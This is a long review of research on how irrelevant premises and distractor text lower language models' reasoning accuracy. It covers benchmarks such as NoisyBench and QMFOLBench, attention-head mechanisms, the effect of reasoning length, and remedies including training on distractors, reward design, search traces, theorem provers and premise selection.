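Akimitsu suggests that models go wrong before they start calculating. Solving a microeconomics problem often depends on first identifying the kind of situation, such as whether a consumer buys some of both goods or spends everything on one. A model that misidentifies it can still reason coherently to a wrong answer. This explanation is plausible, but the grades don't show which step failed or which of the four failures caused it.

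Thirty-seven of the 38 models became less accurate, and the worst affected lost 27.3 points. Across all the trials, models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

These losses are much larger than the one or two points that the strongest models lost on QMFOLBench. This may be because the 38 models include many weaker ones and the problems are harder, since even the best model missed about one in six without a red herring. Ambiguity is another possible cause. Akimitsu checked that each problem's answer stayed the same, but shares the problems only on request to keep them out of training data, so most readers can't judge whether a red herring might reasonably change a problem's meaning. The study also doesn't control for length, though the typical red herring adds only 37 words to a problem of about 226.

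### How irrelevant text acts inside a model

All the evidence above comes from what models write. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside five open-weight models without instruction training. Four have about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the fifth is GPT-2 XL, from 2019.

In one study's main example, a model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" before this lowers the model's internal score for "Berlin", even though the added sentence mentions no city. The aim was to find out whether the irrelevant words count directly against the right answer or weaken it in some other way.

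Researchers examined the models' *attention heads*, small components that collect information from earlier words and pass it on. A head distributes a fixed total of attention, so giving more to one word leaves less for the rest. The researchers scored a head highly if it both attended to the irrelevant text and contributed less to the right answer than it did without that text. They call the highest-scoring heads *intrusion heads*.

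They then split each head's output into the part from the irrelevant text and the part from everything else. The irrelevant part promoted words connected with computers but hardly affected "Berlin" directly. Most of the lost support for "Berlin" came from the question itself contributing less. When they compared the irrelevant text with matched filler instead of no text, this loss was much smaller, but the irrelevant text still promoted distractor words. This suggests that the weaker support for the right answer is largely an effect of adding any text.

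To test whether these heads matter, they used simple factual questions to select about ten heads in each model, then blocked those heads from attending to the context just before the model predicted its next word. On four other benchmarks, including GSM-IC and GSM-DC, this recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors. On GSM-IC, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% without distractors, 47% with them, and 59% with the heads blocked. The average may be somewhat too high. For one of the four benchmarks, a set of medical questions, the main results report a recovery of 63.3%, but the appendix gives 45.3%, which would lower the average to about 52%.

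In a second intervention, Kukreja and colleagues replaced the model's internal state at the last word, at each step, with the state from a run without the distractor. This recovered 97.6% of the loss, but it is weaker evidence of where the problem arises than the figure suggests, because in Llama 3.1 8B they made the replacement at layer 30 of 32. By then the model has mostly chosen its next word, so the replacement comes close to giving it the answer from the clean run.

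The experiments used to identify the heads involve recalling a fact or tracking who gave something to whom, so they provide little evidence about how a model chooses between two applicable rules in a proof. Their irrelevant sentences don't support any inference that looks useful, so the mechanism may better explain why a model overlooks a needed premise than why it follows a dead end. Blocking the heads also requires someone to mark which text they should ignore. When the context contained both useful evidence and irrelevant text, blocking the heads from all of it made the right answer less likely in three of the five models.

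## Does longer reasoning help a model ignore distractors?

Written reasoning helps models ignore distractors when a problem takes several steps, but it can mislead them on questions that need no reasoning. Longer answers are also wrong more often, though this is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems.

Longer reasoning could plausibly help or hurt. A model that reasons in writing can try the rule that every careful person is punctual and backtrack if it doesn't help prove the conclusion, which a model that answers at once cannot do. But once a model has written that Mara is punctual, it may keep building on that statement, and a longer answer has more steps where an irrelevant premise could enter the argument.

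### Switching reasoning on and off

The most direct evidence comes from testing the same model with reasoning on and off. Zheng and colleagues did this with two models on formal deduction, and distractors reduced both models' accuracy far less when reasoning was on.

A model may still reason when its reasoning mode is off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B averaged 11,394 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition with the mode on and 4,062 with it off. Comparing the two settings may therefore understate the benefit of reasoning, since it compares more reasoning with less rather than with none.

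Comparisons between different models give mixed results. On the word problems in *DAGGER*, distractors lowered the scores of reasoning models by 14 to 20 points and those of ordinary models by up to 41, but the reasoning models used about five times as many tokens. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use tools, found reasoning models less robust to noise in most of its settings. It attributes this to their carefully cleaned training data, which makes them tend to invent explanations that make the noise seem sensible. The models in these comparisons also differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the differences in their results.

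*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* compares reasoning models with their base models. The reasoning models mentioned distractors more often, including in their wrong answers. This is consistent with the concern that reasoning draws irrelevant material into the argument, although a model that writes more will also mention more material, relevant or not.

### NoisyBench

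*Lost in the Noise* makes the broadest case that reasoning models are fragile. Its benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven datasets:

- **Answering from retrieved documents:** SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique.
- **Reasoning:** BBEH-Mini (mostly logic), AIME25 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).
- **Alignment:** two sets of questions about a model's self-awareness and survival instinct, and BBQ, a test of social bias.
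- **Tool use:** the retail and airline tasks from TauBench.

Each of the 2,766 questions comes in four versions. One has no distractors, one has random documents, one has an unrelated chat history, and one has a "hard negative", a text that resembles the question but doesn't help answer it. The retrieval datasets already contained hard negatives. For reasoning and alignment questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and a language model filtered out any that changed or revealed the answer.

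The table gives each model's average score over the eleven datasets.

| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
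| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The relative drop of "up to 80%" that the paper's abstract reports for state-of-the-art models comes from the weakest model in the table, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. These averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and this model's score on TauBench's retail tasks fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its eleven scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average fell from 80.2 to 57.0, a drop of 29%, which is still large.

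The harm from distractors varied greatly between datasets. Hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 70.2 to 35.2 on BBEH-Mini, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on AIME25. The AIME25 distractors were much shorter, while those in most other datasets exceeded 12,000 tokens, about twenty times the combined length of the twenty distractor rules in QMFOLBench. NoisyBench has no version with neutral filler of equal length, so these scores don't separate the effect of length from that of content. In a separate test, mixtures of distractor types did more harm than any single type of the same total length, so length doesn't explain all of the harm.

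The NoisyBench team sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how similar their sentence embeddings were. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer reasoning. The groups mix all three kinds of distractor, so the most similar pairs are probably mostly hard negatives and the least similar mostly random text. The trend may therefore reflect other differences between the kinds of distractor.

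The team also generated five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate for every model and dataset in this test. Without distractors, longer answers were still less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but were more accurate on Musique and the retail tasks. All seven NoisyBench models are reasoning models, so the results don't show whether they would have done better with less reasoning.

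### Counting an apple and an orange

The ranking method comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which looked for tasks on which more reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest tasks, the prompt starts with a statement like "You have an apple and an orange", followed by one to five distractors and a question about how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. The distractors are numerical statements, such as a probability that the fruits have certain properties, or snippets of Python code. Each version has 2,500 questions.

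Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" setup, they gave the model a token budget and told it to use the whole budget, or turned reasoning off where possible. For OpenAI's models, they used the built-in low, medium and high settings. In the "natural" setup, they left the reasoning length up to the model, sampled five answers per question, and compared the shortest with the longest. The table shows how accuracy on the numerical version changed as reasoning grew longer.

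| Models | Controlled | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| o3 and o3-mini | Stayed near perfect | Stayed near perfect |
| o4-mini | Rose with several distractors | Fell with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose, then levelled off | Fell |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Fell most |

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on this version, and to about 80% on the Python version in the controlled setup. With five numerical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's shortest natural answers were right about 70% of the time and its longest about 30%. In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues read, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

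The controlled results are better evidence that reasoning did harm. These experiments tested every question at every budget, so harder questions can't explain why the Claude models got worse. But a model told to spend thousands of tokens counting two fruits may infer that the question is harder than it looks. Gema and colleagues partly addressed this with a prompt that said the model need not use its whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on the numerical version, though that prompt also mentioned a budget.

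Claude was almost always right without reasoning, so the task could hardly have shown a benefit from it. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM-IC, where the model has to do some arithmetic. In another variant, one question gives the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models tended to recognise the birthday paradox and apply its solution instead of answering 1. In the controlled setup, adding distractors to this variant tended to raise accuracy, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

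All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Later studies have mostly changed the task as well as the models, so it is unclear whether current Claude models would still make these mistakes.

### Why long answers are often wrong

Length and accuracy can be negatively correlated even if reasoning always helps, because harder problems lead to both longer answers and more errors. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on each easy problem and gets 95% right, and uses 5,000 on each hard problem and gets 60% right. If we limited it to 1,000 tokens on the hard problems, it might get only 30% of them right.

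Comparing several answers to the same question removes this difficulty, as Gema and colleagues intended, but the attempts can still differ from one another. In one attempt at Mara's problem, a model may find the right rules immediately and finish in two steps. In another, it may follow the rule about punctuality, go wrong, and add more steps without recovering. The second attempt is longer because it went wrong, so stopping it earlier would not have made it right.

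Gema and colleagues tested models on logic-grid puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out, for instance, who lives in which house. The relationship between reasoning length and accuracy depended on how the length was set. When models chose their own length, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. When the prompt set the budget, more reasoning improved accuracy for four models and had no clear effect on the other five. The largest puzzles contained no distracting clues, but longer answers were still less accurate when models chose the length, so this correlation can appear without distractors.

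*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) supports the same explanation. Among answers to the same question, shorter ones were generally more accurate, but the fraction of failed steps predicted errors more consistently than length did.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to vary the length of answers while holding the approach constant. They sampled many answers to each problem and paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that a language model judged to follow the same plan. In one small Qwen model, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 across all answers and about zero once the plan was fixed. Across thirteen reasoning models on MATH 500, the longer answer in a pair was only half a percentage point less accurate on average. Where longer answers did better, the extra text tended to contain checks rather than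 elaboration.

These problems had no added distractors. A distractor may lead the model to choose a worse plan, and comparing only answers with the same plan would hide that effect. With distractors, the method could therefore show whether wordiness matters, but not whether reasoning gives a distractor more chances to mislead the model.

### Irrelevant text can shorten reasoning

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put long passages from Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and found that five newer models reasoned less and were less accurate. This is evidence against the idea that distractors do their harm by making models reason too long.

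| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare | Tokens alone | Tokens with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues analysed, most of the missing text would have come after the model's first candidate answer, where it normally checks its work. To test whether the context caused this, they took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model continue from there. It stopped reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt contained only the problem, and in 46% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The preceding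 reasoning was identical, so the context must have caused the difference.

They then tested whether more reasoning would restore accuracy. They added "Wait, let's check everything again." to the end of the reasoning written with Shakespeare in the prompt. With the passages still in the prompt, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% and Qwen3.5's from 67.8% to 68.5%, or about five and three more problems out of 400. When they also removed the passages, accuracy rose to 71.8% for Gemma and 69.3% for Qwen3.5. Extra checking seems to help a little, and it works better without the irrelevant text.

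Reasoning length alone doesn't explain the loss in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small Olmo model on problems with irrelevant text. When a prompt contained 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, the training lengthened the model's reasoning from 1,611 to 2,606 tokens but barely changed its accuracy, which rose from 89.1% to 89.8%.

These results may differ from NoisyBench's because Shakespeare is easy to recognise as irrelevant. A distractor that resembles the question gives a model something to investigate, while a long unrelated passage seems to make it stop checking sooner. In NoisyBench, outputs also became slightly shorter as distractors became longer. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that distractors in images lower accuracy with little change in the length of reasoning. Accuracy can fall whether reasoning gets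 longer, gets shorter or stays the same, so length is unlikely to be the common cause.

### What a controlled test would need

A controlled test would use the same problems with and without distractors, and the experimenter, not the model, would set the amount of reasoning. The test would measure whether extra reasoning helps less, or does more harm, when distractors are present. The problems should be ones the model solves only some of the time, because *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length mattered mainly on such questions.

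An experimenter can vary the length of reasoning by having a model reason once, cutting copies of the text after 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and making the model answer from each copy. All the answers come from one attempt, so a bad start affects them equally. If the model is often right after 500 tokens and wrong after 2,000, and a distractor enters the argument in between, the additional reasoning probably caused the errors. To study longer reasoning than the model would normally produce, the experimenter could add a request to check again, as Rodionov and colleagues did.

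The test should also separate the effect of the reasoning's content from the effect of its token count. In a second experiment, Wang and Reid rewrote reasoning in more words while keeping the same steps, which typically raised accuracy by one to four points. Filler of equal length with no reasoning did not raise accuracy. A similar control here would show whether rejecting a distractor requires a model to examine it or only to do more computation before answering.

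Finally, someone would have to check whether the model used each distractor as evidence or mentioned it only to dismiss it.

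## Can training or outside tools make models more robust?

Training can make small models much better at handling distractors, at least on problems like those they trained on. Outside tools help when they do something the model does badly, such as keeping track of a search, but they also add new ways to fail. Instructions in the prompt help less. On GSM-IC, telling a model that it could ignore irrelevant details recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

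### Training on problems with distractors

The clearest evidence comes from the original FLD corpus. Morishita and colleagues trained T5-base, a small language model from 2019, on 30,000 generated deduction problems. One version trained on problems without distractors, and another on problems with up to about twenty. The two training sets matched in range of proof depths, complexity of formulas and variety of wording. Before each test, every model also trained on 300 problems of the kind it would be tested on. The table gives proof accuracy in per cent.

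| Main training | Test without distractors | Test with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 31.0 |
| Problems without distractors | 76.4 | 56.7 |
| Problems with distractors | 75.2 | 66.8 |

Training with distractors raised accuracy by ten points on problems with distractors and lowered it by about one point on the rest. The benefit may be larger for a model with no other exposure to distractors, because even the model in the middle row received 300 problems with distractors before the second test. On GSM-DC, where the model trained without distractors had no such exposure, the benefit was about four times as large.

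This comparison isolates the distractors from everything except length, so part of the gain may come from practice with longer problems.

The 2024 successor corpus produced larger gains on much stronger models, but it is harder to tell whether the distractors caused them. Morishita and colleagues trained models of up to 70 billion parameters on it and tested them on 31 benchmarks. Scores rose by up to 30 points on logical reasoning, up to 10 on mathematics and coding, and 5 on BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Besides near-miss distractors, the new corpus has a vocabulary of about 100,000 words instead of 15,000, about 50 rules of inference instead of 13, and more varied phrasing. Any of these could have raised the scores. The team also built a version without distractors, which is the right baseline for measuring their effect, but the headline gains are relative to models with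 no extra training.

Learning the random, made-up facts in the training corpus can displace true ones that the model already knew. Morishita and colleagues found it critically important to use a training method that prevents this forgetting.

### Rewarding the choice of evidence

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer. A model that reaches the right answer by luck or from memory gets the same reward as one that found the relevant evidence, and a wrong answer gets no reward whether the model was distracted or lacked the knowledge. *Lost in the Noise*, the paper that introduced NoisyBench, proposes an additional reward called RARE (Rationale-Aware Reward) to distinguish these cases.

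Each question in the training data, NoisyInstruct, comes with a distractor, a hint that helps solve it, both, or neither. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases information it identifies as useful into a marked span. A second language model compares the span with the true hint and gives a reward if they match. The first model also receives the usual reward for a correct answer. It writes three responses to each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

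The table gives scores on NoisyBench with hard negatives, the distractors that resemble the question. The scores are harmonic means over the eleven datasets. "Imitation" means ordinary supervised training on answers and hints.

| Model | No training | Prompting | Imitation | Answer reward | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
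| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about two points to the answer reward in all three models. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Imitation made both Qwen models much worse, which the paper attributes to forgetting. Three automatic methods for rewriting prompts or organising the context helped little, partly because they sometimes removed information the task needed.

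The paper reports that RARE had a much larger effect on Qwen3-4B with random documents, raising the average from 38.1 to 55.5. But the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of only 44.6, so the gain is about 6.5 points. Most of that gain comes from one dataset, BBEH-Mini, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4.

The two-point gains are consistent but small, and the table gives no margins of error. Untrained Qwen3-4B scores 24.6 in this table but 32.7 in the benchmark's main results, although the appendix names the same version of the model for both. Reinforcement learning and RARE together gained less than one point over the higher baseline.

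During training with RARE, the share of responses that followed a distractor fell steadily, as intended. But the reward depends only on what the model copied, not on whether its later reasoning used it. The reward also requires knowing which information is useful. Identifying that information takes a lot of work for ordinary questions, but a program that generates logic problems already has the support set, so it could give this reward without a second language model.

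### Training on search

Another approach is to teach a model how to search for a proof. In 2026, Opedal and colleagues trained small models to imitate A\*, an algorithm for finding shortest paths.

A\* keeps a list of statements that it has derived but not yet built on. It always continues from the statement c with the lowest value of

f(c) = w(c) + h(c)

where w(c) is the depth of the shallowest proof of c found so far, and h(c) is an estimate of how many more steps lead from c to the goal. Provided that the estimates are consistent with one another and never too high, A\* finds a proof of the smallest possible depth.

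Suppose that Mara is an archivist and the goal is to prove that she keeps records, with these rules:

- Every archivist is careful.
- Every careful person keeps records.
- Every archivist drinks tea.
- Everyone who drinks tea is patient.

A\* starts from the fact that Mara is an archivist and derives that she is careful and that she drinks tea. Both statements have w = 1. "Mara is careful" is one step from the goal, so h = 1 and f = 2. No chain of rules leads from drinking tea to keeping records, so h and f are both infinite for "Mara drinks tea". A\* therefore continues from "Mara is careful", derives that she keeps records, and stops.

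If h is zero for every statement, A\* becomes Dijkstra's algorithm, which doesn't use any estimate of the distance to the goal. It builds on every statement of depth 1 before any of depth 2, so it also derives that Mara is patient.

Opedal and colleagues turned such searches into training text, called *search traces*, by writing out each inference in the order that the algorithm made it. The A\* trace for Mara has three inferences (careful, drinks tea, keeps records), but the proof needs only two. Even with ideal guidance, then, the search includes some useless steps, though it doesn't build on them. The researchers therefore measure efficiency in two ways. The trace's efficiency is 2/3 based on all inferences, and 2/2 based only on the statements that the search builds on, "archivist" and "careful".

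They tried two estimates of h. The *true cost-to-go* is the actual number of remaining steps. An algorithm can calculate it only by solving the problem first, so it is useful for producing training data but not for solving new problems. The *dependency heuristic* treats a rule as usable when any one of its conditions is met. If the problem also contained "Everyone who drinks tea and sails keeps records", this heuristic would place "Mara drinks tea" one step from the goal, even if nothing says that Mara sails. Distractors with unmet conditions can therefore make its estimates too low.

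The models, Llama 3.2 with 1 or 3 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the traces. Opedal and colleagues then continued with reinforcement learning and compared four rewards. All four give nothing for an incorrect proof:

- **Correctness** gives 1 for any correct proof.
- **Step count** gives less as the proof gets longer than the shortest one.
- **Two A\* rewards**, one for each version of h, give less as the model builds on statements with high values of f.

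For the A\* rewards, let x be the sum of f over the statements that the model built on, and let x\* be the same sum for A\*'s trace. The reward is 2^(1 − x/x\*). It is 1 if the two sums are equal and 1/2 if the model's sum is twice A\*'s. Taken literally, the version that uses the true cost-to-go gives a reward of 0 to a correct proof that builds on even one dead end, because f is infinite there.

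On ProofWriter problems of depth 3 or more, the untrained models proved almost nothing and often invented rules. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model reached up to 93.5% proof accuracy, compared with 79.6% for the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 with ten worked examples in its prompt. The correctness reward produced the most accurate models, while the other three rewards produced more efficient proofs.

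Perfect guidance was less useful on DeepRD, the problem generator from Rameshkumar and colleagues, with problems that had four to eight branches and needed five to ten steps. Models that imitated traces with the true cost-to-go solved few of these problems, though the proofs they completed were efficient. Models that imitated Dijkstra's undirected search had the highest accuracy but the least efficient proofs. A plausible reason is that a perfectly guided trace always picks the right branch without showing how to recognise it, whereas a broad search doesn't require picking the right branch in advance. Efficiency is easy to overstate because Opedal and colleagues calculate it only for correct proofs, and a model that solves few problems may be solving the easy ones.

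Distractors that link together into chains enlarge the search the same way DeepRD's branches do. When a problem has many of these distractors, teaching a model to explore may therefore work better than showing it the shortest route.

### How far the gains carry over

Opedal and colleagues trained and tested each model on problems from the same source, so their results don't show whether a model that learned to search on ProofWriter could search on problems from other sources. Every goal was also provable, and the prompt told the model so, which nobody can guarantee in practice. The models therefore never had to decide that a conclusion was Unknown, the case in which distractors hurt some models in QMFOLBench.

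Experiments with FLD directly tested whether training on one corpus helps on another. T5 got 54.5% of FLD proofs right after training on RuleTaker and then on 300 FLD problems, and 54.7% after training on the 300 problems alone. RuleTaker had given it plenty of practice with unneeded premises, but this did not help on FLD, which has different rules of inference. Training on FLD carried over better, raising accuracy on RuleTaker problems from 70.1% to 76.7%, though training on RuleTaker itself gave 92.4%. Morishita and colleagues attribute the difference to FLD's basic inference rules, from which all other valid rules can be built.

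Training a larger T5 model on FLD raised its proof accuracy on EntailmentBank, a set of proofs written by people. Accuracy rose from 36.8% to 39.2% on the version without distractors and from 31.2% to 32.6% on the version with them, with margins of error of about one point. If the model had learned a general ability to ignore irrelevant statements, the gain should have been larger on the version with distractors.

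These models are small and predate 2024, and the wider gains from the successor corpus suggest that larger models may transfer more of what they learn. NoisyInstruct's questions also came from different sources than NoisyBench's, so RARE's modest gains carried over to new tasks.

### Translating the problem for a solver

In principle, a language model could translate the premises into formal logic and leave the proof to a theorem prover, which isn't affected by similar wording. This method is called *autoformalisation*. If the translation is correct, adding a distractor can't invalidate the proof.

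Hoppe and colleagues found that distractors cause errors at the step where a model translates a problem for a prover. They used 520 yes-or-no problems covering nine patterns of inference and added up to four encyclopedic, logical or tautological sentences before each one. Seven models from 2024 answered in three ways: directly, after reasoning step by step in English, or by translating the problem for a prover. The prompts warned that some details might be irrelevant, and two of the three worked examples contained such details.

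When the models reasoned in English, noise hardly affected their average accuracy, which stayed at 73–74%. When they translated the problems for a prover, the average fell by 4 to 11 points, depending on the type of noise. GPT-4o-mini did better with the prover than with step-by-step reasoning when there was no noise (84% versus 80%), but worse when there was logical noise (73% versus 81%).

Encyclopedic sentences did the least harm, apparently because the models left them out of the translation. The models tried to translate the logical sentences, and each additional one lowered accuracy. Tautologies such as "True is not false" led models to write symbols for "true" and "false", which the formal language did not define.

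A single faulty formula can make the whole translation unreadable, so the prover never gets to the needed premises. A model that makes such an error in 1% of sentences would successfully translate a four-sentence problem 96% of the time, but the same problem with twenty distractors only 79% of the time. The three weakest models produced readable translations for 4% to 37% of the noisy problems. When a translation was unreadable, Hoppe and colleagues substituted a random answer, which pulled the scores towards 50%.

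When the prover could read the translation, accuracy was higher than with informal reasoning for most types of noise. This supports having the model use the prover when the translation is readable and reason in English otherwise.

When the models were given error messages and tried again, they made fewer syntax errors, but their accuracy did not consistently rise. Many of the repaired translations probably parsed but misstated the problem. Such mistakes are more dangerous than syntax errors, because the prover then returns a definite answer to a different problem.

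These figures come from older models, and newer ones may well translate more reliably. But the prover still can't check whether a formula means the same as the English sentence.

### Do other tools help?

*Are Tools All We Need?* examines whether tools simpler than a prover help when a problem contains semantic distractors. It tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini with a calculator on GSM8K word problems, and with tools for searching and reading sentences on HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of text.

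The study changes one thing at a time to find out where the model loses accuracy. The model first reasons without tools, then writes in the format of tool calls but has no tools, then calls a calculator that returns nothing useful, and finally gets a working calculator. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly, averaged over the original problems and four altered versions.

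| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning without tools | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-call format only | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

All three models did best without the calculator. The paper calls the loss a "tool-use tax" and attributes most of it to the procedure of calling tools. That share is uncertain, because a calculator that returns nothing useful may confuse a model in ways that a working one would not. This uncertainty doesn't affect the comparison between the top and bottom rows.

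With the calculator, the models solved many problems that they got wrong with the useless one, but they could solve between 90% and 95% of those problems without any tool. Even when the calculator returned the correct final answer, GPT-4.1-mini got 18% of the problems wrong. On HotpotQA, using tools lowered scores by at most 2.5 points.

The calculator made these models worse at arithmetic problems in general, but not more sensitive to distractors. On what appear to be the original GSM8K problems, it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 17.8 points, more than on any of the altered versions. Qwen3-4B also lost the most on the originals, while Qwen3-32B lost about the same amount with and without distractors. Without tools, average accuracy on the altered versions was three to seven points lower than on the originals. With the calculator, the difference was about two points at most, and two models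 did slightly better on the altered versions.

*Lost in the Noise* gives better evidence that tools can make models less robust to distractors. Giving reasoning models a retriever and a calculator improved their scores on clean inputs but lowered them when the input contained distractors. The paper suggests that the models relied on whatever the tools returned and carried early mistakes into later steps. A model may also call a retriever repeatedly because of a distractor and collect more irrelevant text.

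In the tool study, a small classifier was trained to decide, whenever the model was about to answer, whether it should take another step with the tools first. Combined with a prompt to reflect on each calculation, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.6% to 74.9% on held-out GSM8K problems. Reasoning without tools was still more accurate, at about 83%.

### Selecting premises before proving

Yang and colleagues found that noise made o4-mini worse at choosing axioms but hardly affected the validity of its inferences. That suggests making the choice of premises a separate step.

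Automated theorem provers had this problem long before language models did. A library of formal mathematics can contain tens of thousands of statements, and a prover that considers all of them may run out of time. One common method starts from the symbols in the conclusion, selects premises that share a symbol with it, adds the symbols in those premises, and repeats. To prove that Mara keeps records, it would first select the rule that careful people keep records and the fact that Mara is an archivist, because each shares a symbol with the conclusion. In the next round, it would add the rule that archivists are careful. Symbols that occur everywhere would soon cause the method to select the whole library, so such methods usually give more weight to rare ones.

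This method removes disconnected distractors well but handles connected ones poorly. For example, the distractor "Every careful person is punctual" shares a predicate with the proof, so the method may select it along with the relevant premises.

Keeping a useless premise wastes time, but discarding a needed one can make the conclusion unprovable and change the correct label from True to Unknown. The risk grows with the size of the proof. If a proof needs twenty premises, a selector that keeps each one 98% of the time would keep them all only about two-thirds of the time. Provers reduce the risk by trying several selections of different sizes, and a system built on a language model could do the same before answering Unknown.

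LogicTree, the system by He and Roy, selects premises again at every step instead of once at the start. It works as follows:

1. A program ranks the given facts and begins with the most promising one.
2. A language model picks the rules whose conditions that fact meets, fully or in part.
3. For each rule, the model draws one inference. If a condition is still unmet, it looks for the missing fact among everything given or derived so far.
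4. The model checks whether the new fact proves or refutes the conclusion. If not, the program continues from the new fact, and it backtracks when a branch leads nowhere.

Choosing a rule first and then any missing facts avoids considering every combination of facts and rules at once. The program also stores every derived fact, so a result from one branch is available in the others.

He and Roy tested the system on five deduction datasets, including ProofWriter and PrOntoQA-OOD, and checked the proofs by hand. They counted a proof as correct if the chain leading to the conclusion was valid, regardless of failed attempts along the way. With GPT-4o, average proof accuracy was 95.6%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The system with GPT-4o also beat o3-mini, an early reasoning model, by 7.6 points.

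Trying the most promising premises first accounts for part of the gain. On ProofWriter, trying premises in random order took 47.0 steps on average and reached 91.7% accuracy. He and Roy's word-overlap ranking cut the average to 23.5 steps and raised accuracy to 97.0%. Ranking by a language model was less effective on both measures. Ranking is also safer than filtering, since a needed premise that ranks low is tried later rather than discarded.

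LogicTree filters out facts that have no overlap with any rule, which is safe when a dataset uses the same words throughout. In ordinary prose, though, the fact might be that Mara "works in an archive" while the rule is about archivists. A filter based on shared words could then discard the fact the proof depends on. He and Roy acknowledge that their ranking may not suit text without a clear sentence structure, and that someone must separate the facts from the rules beforehand.

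LogicTree was not tested on the same problems with and without distractors. The datasets contain unneeded premises, so LogicTree can evidently handle them, but its advantage over ordinary reasoning may come as much from backtracking and stored results as from better selection of premises.
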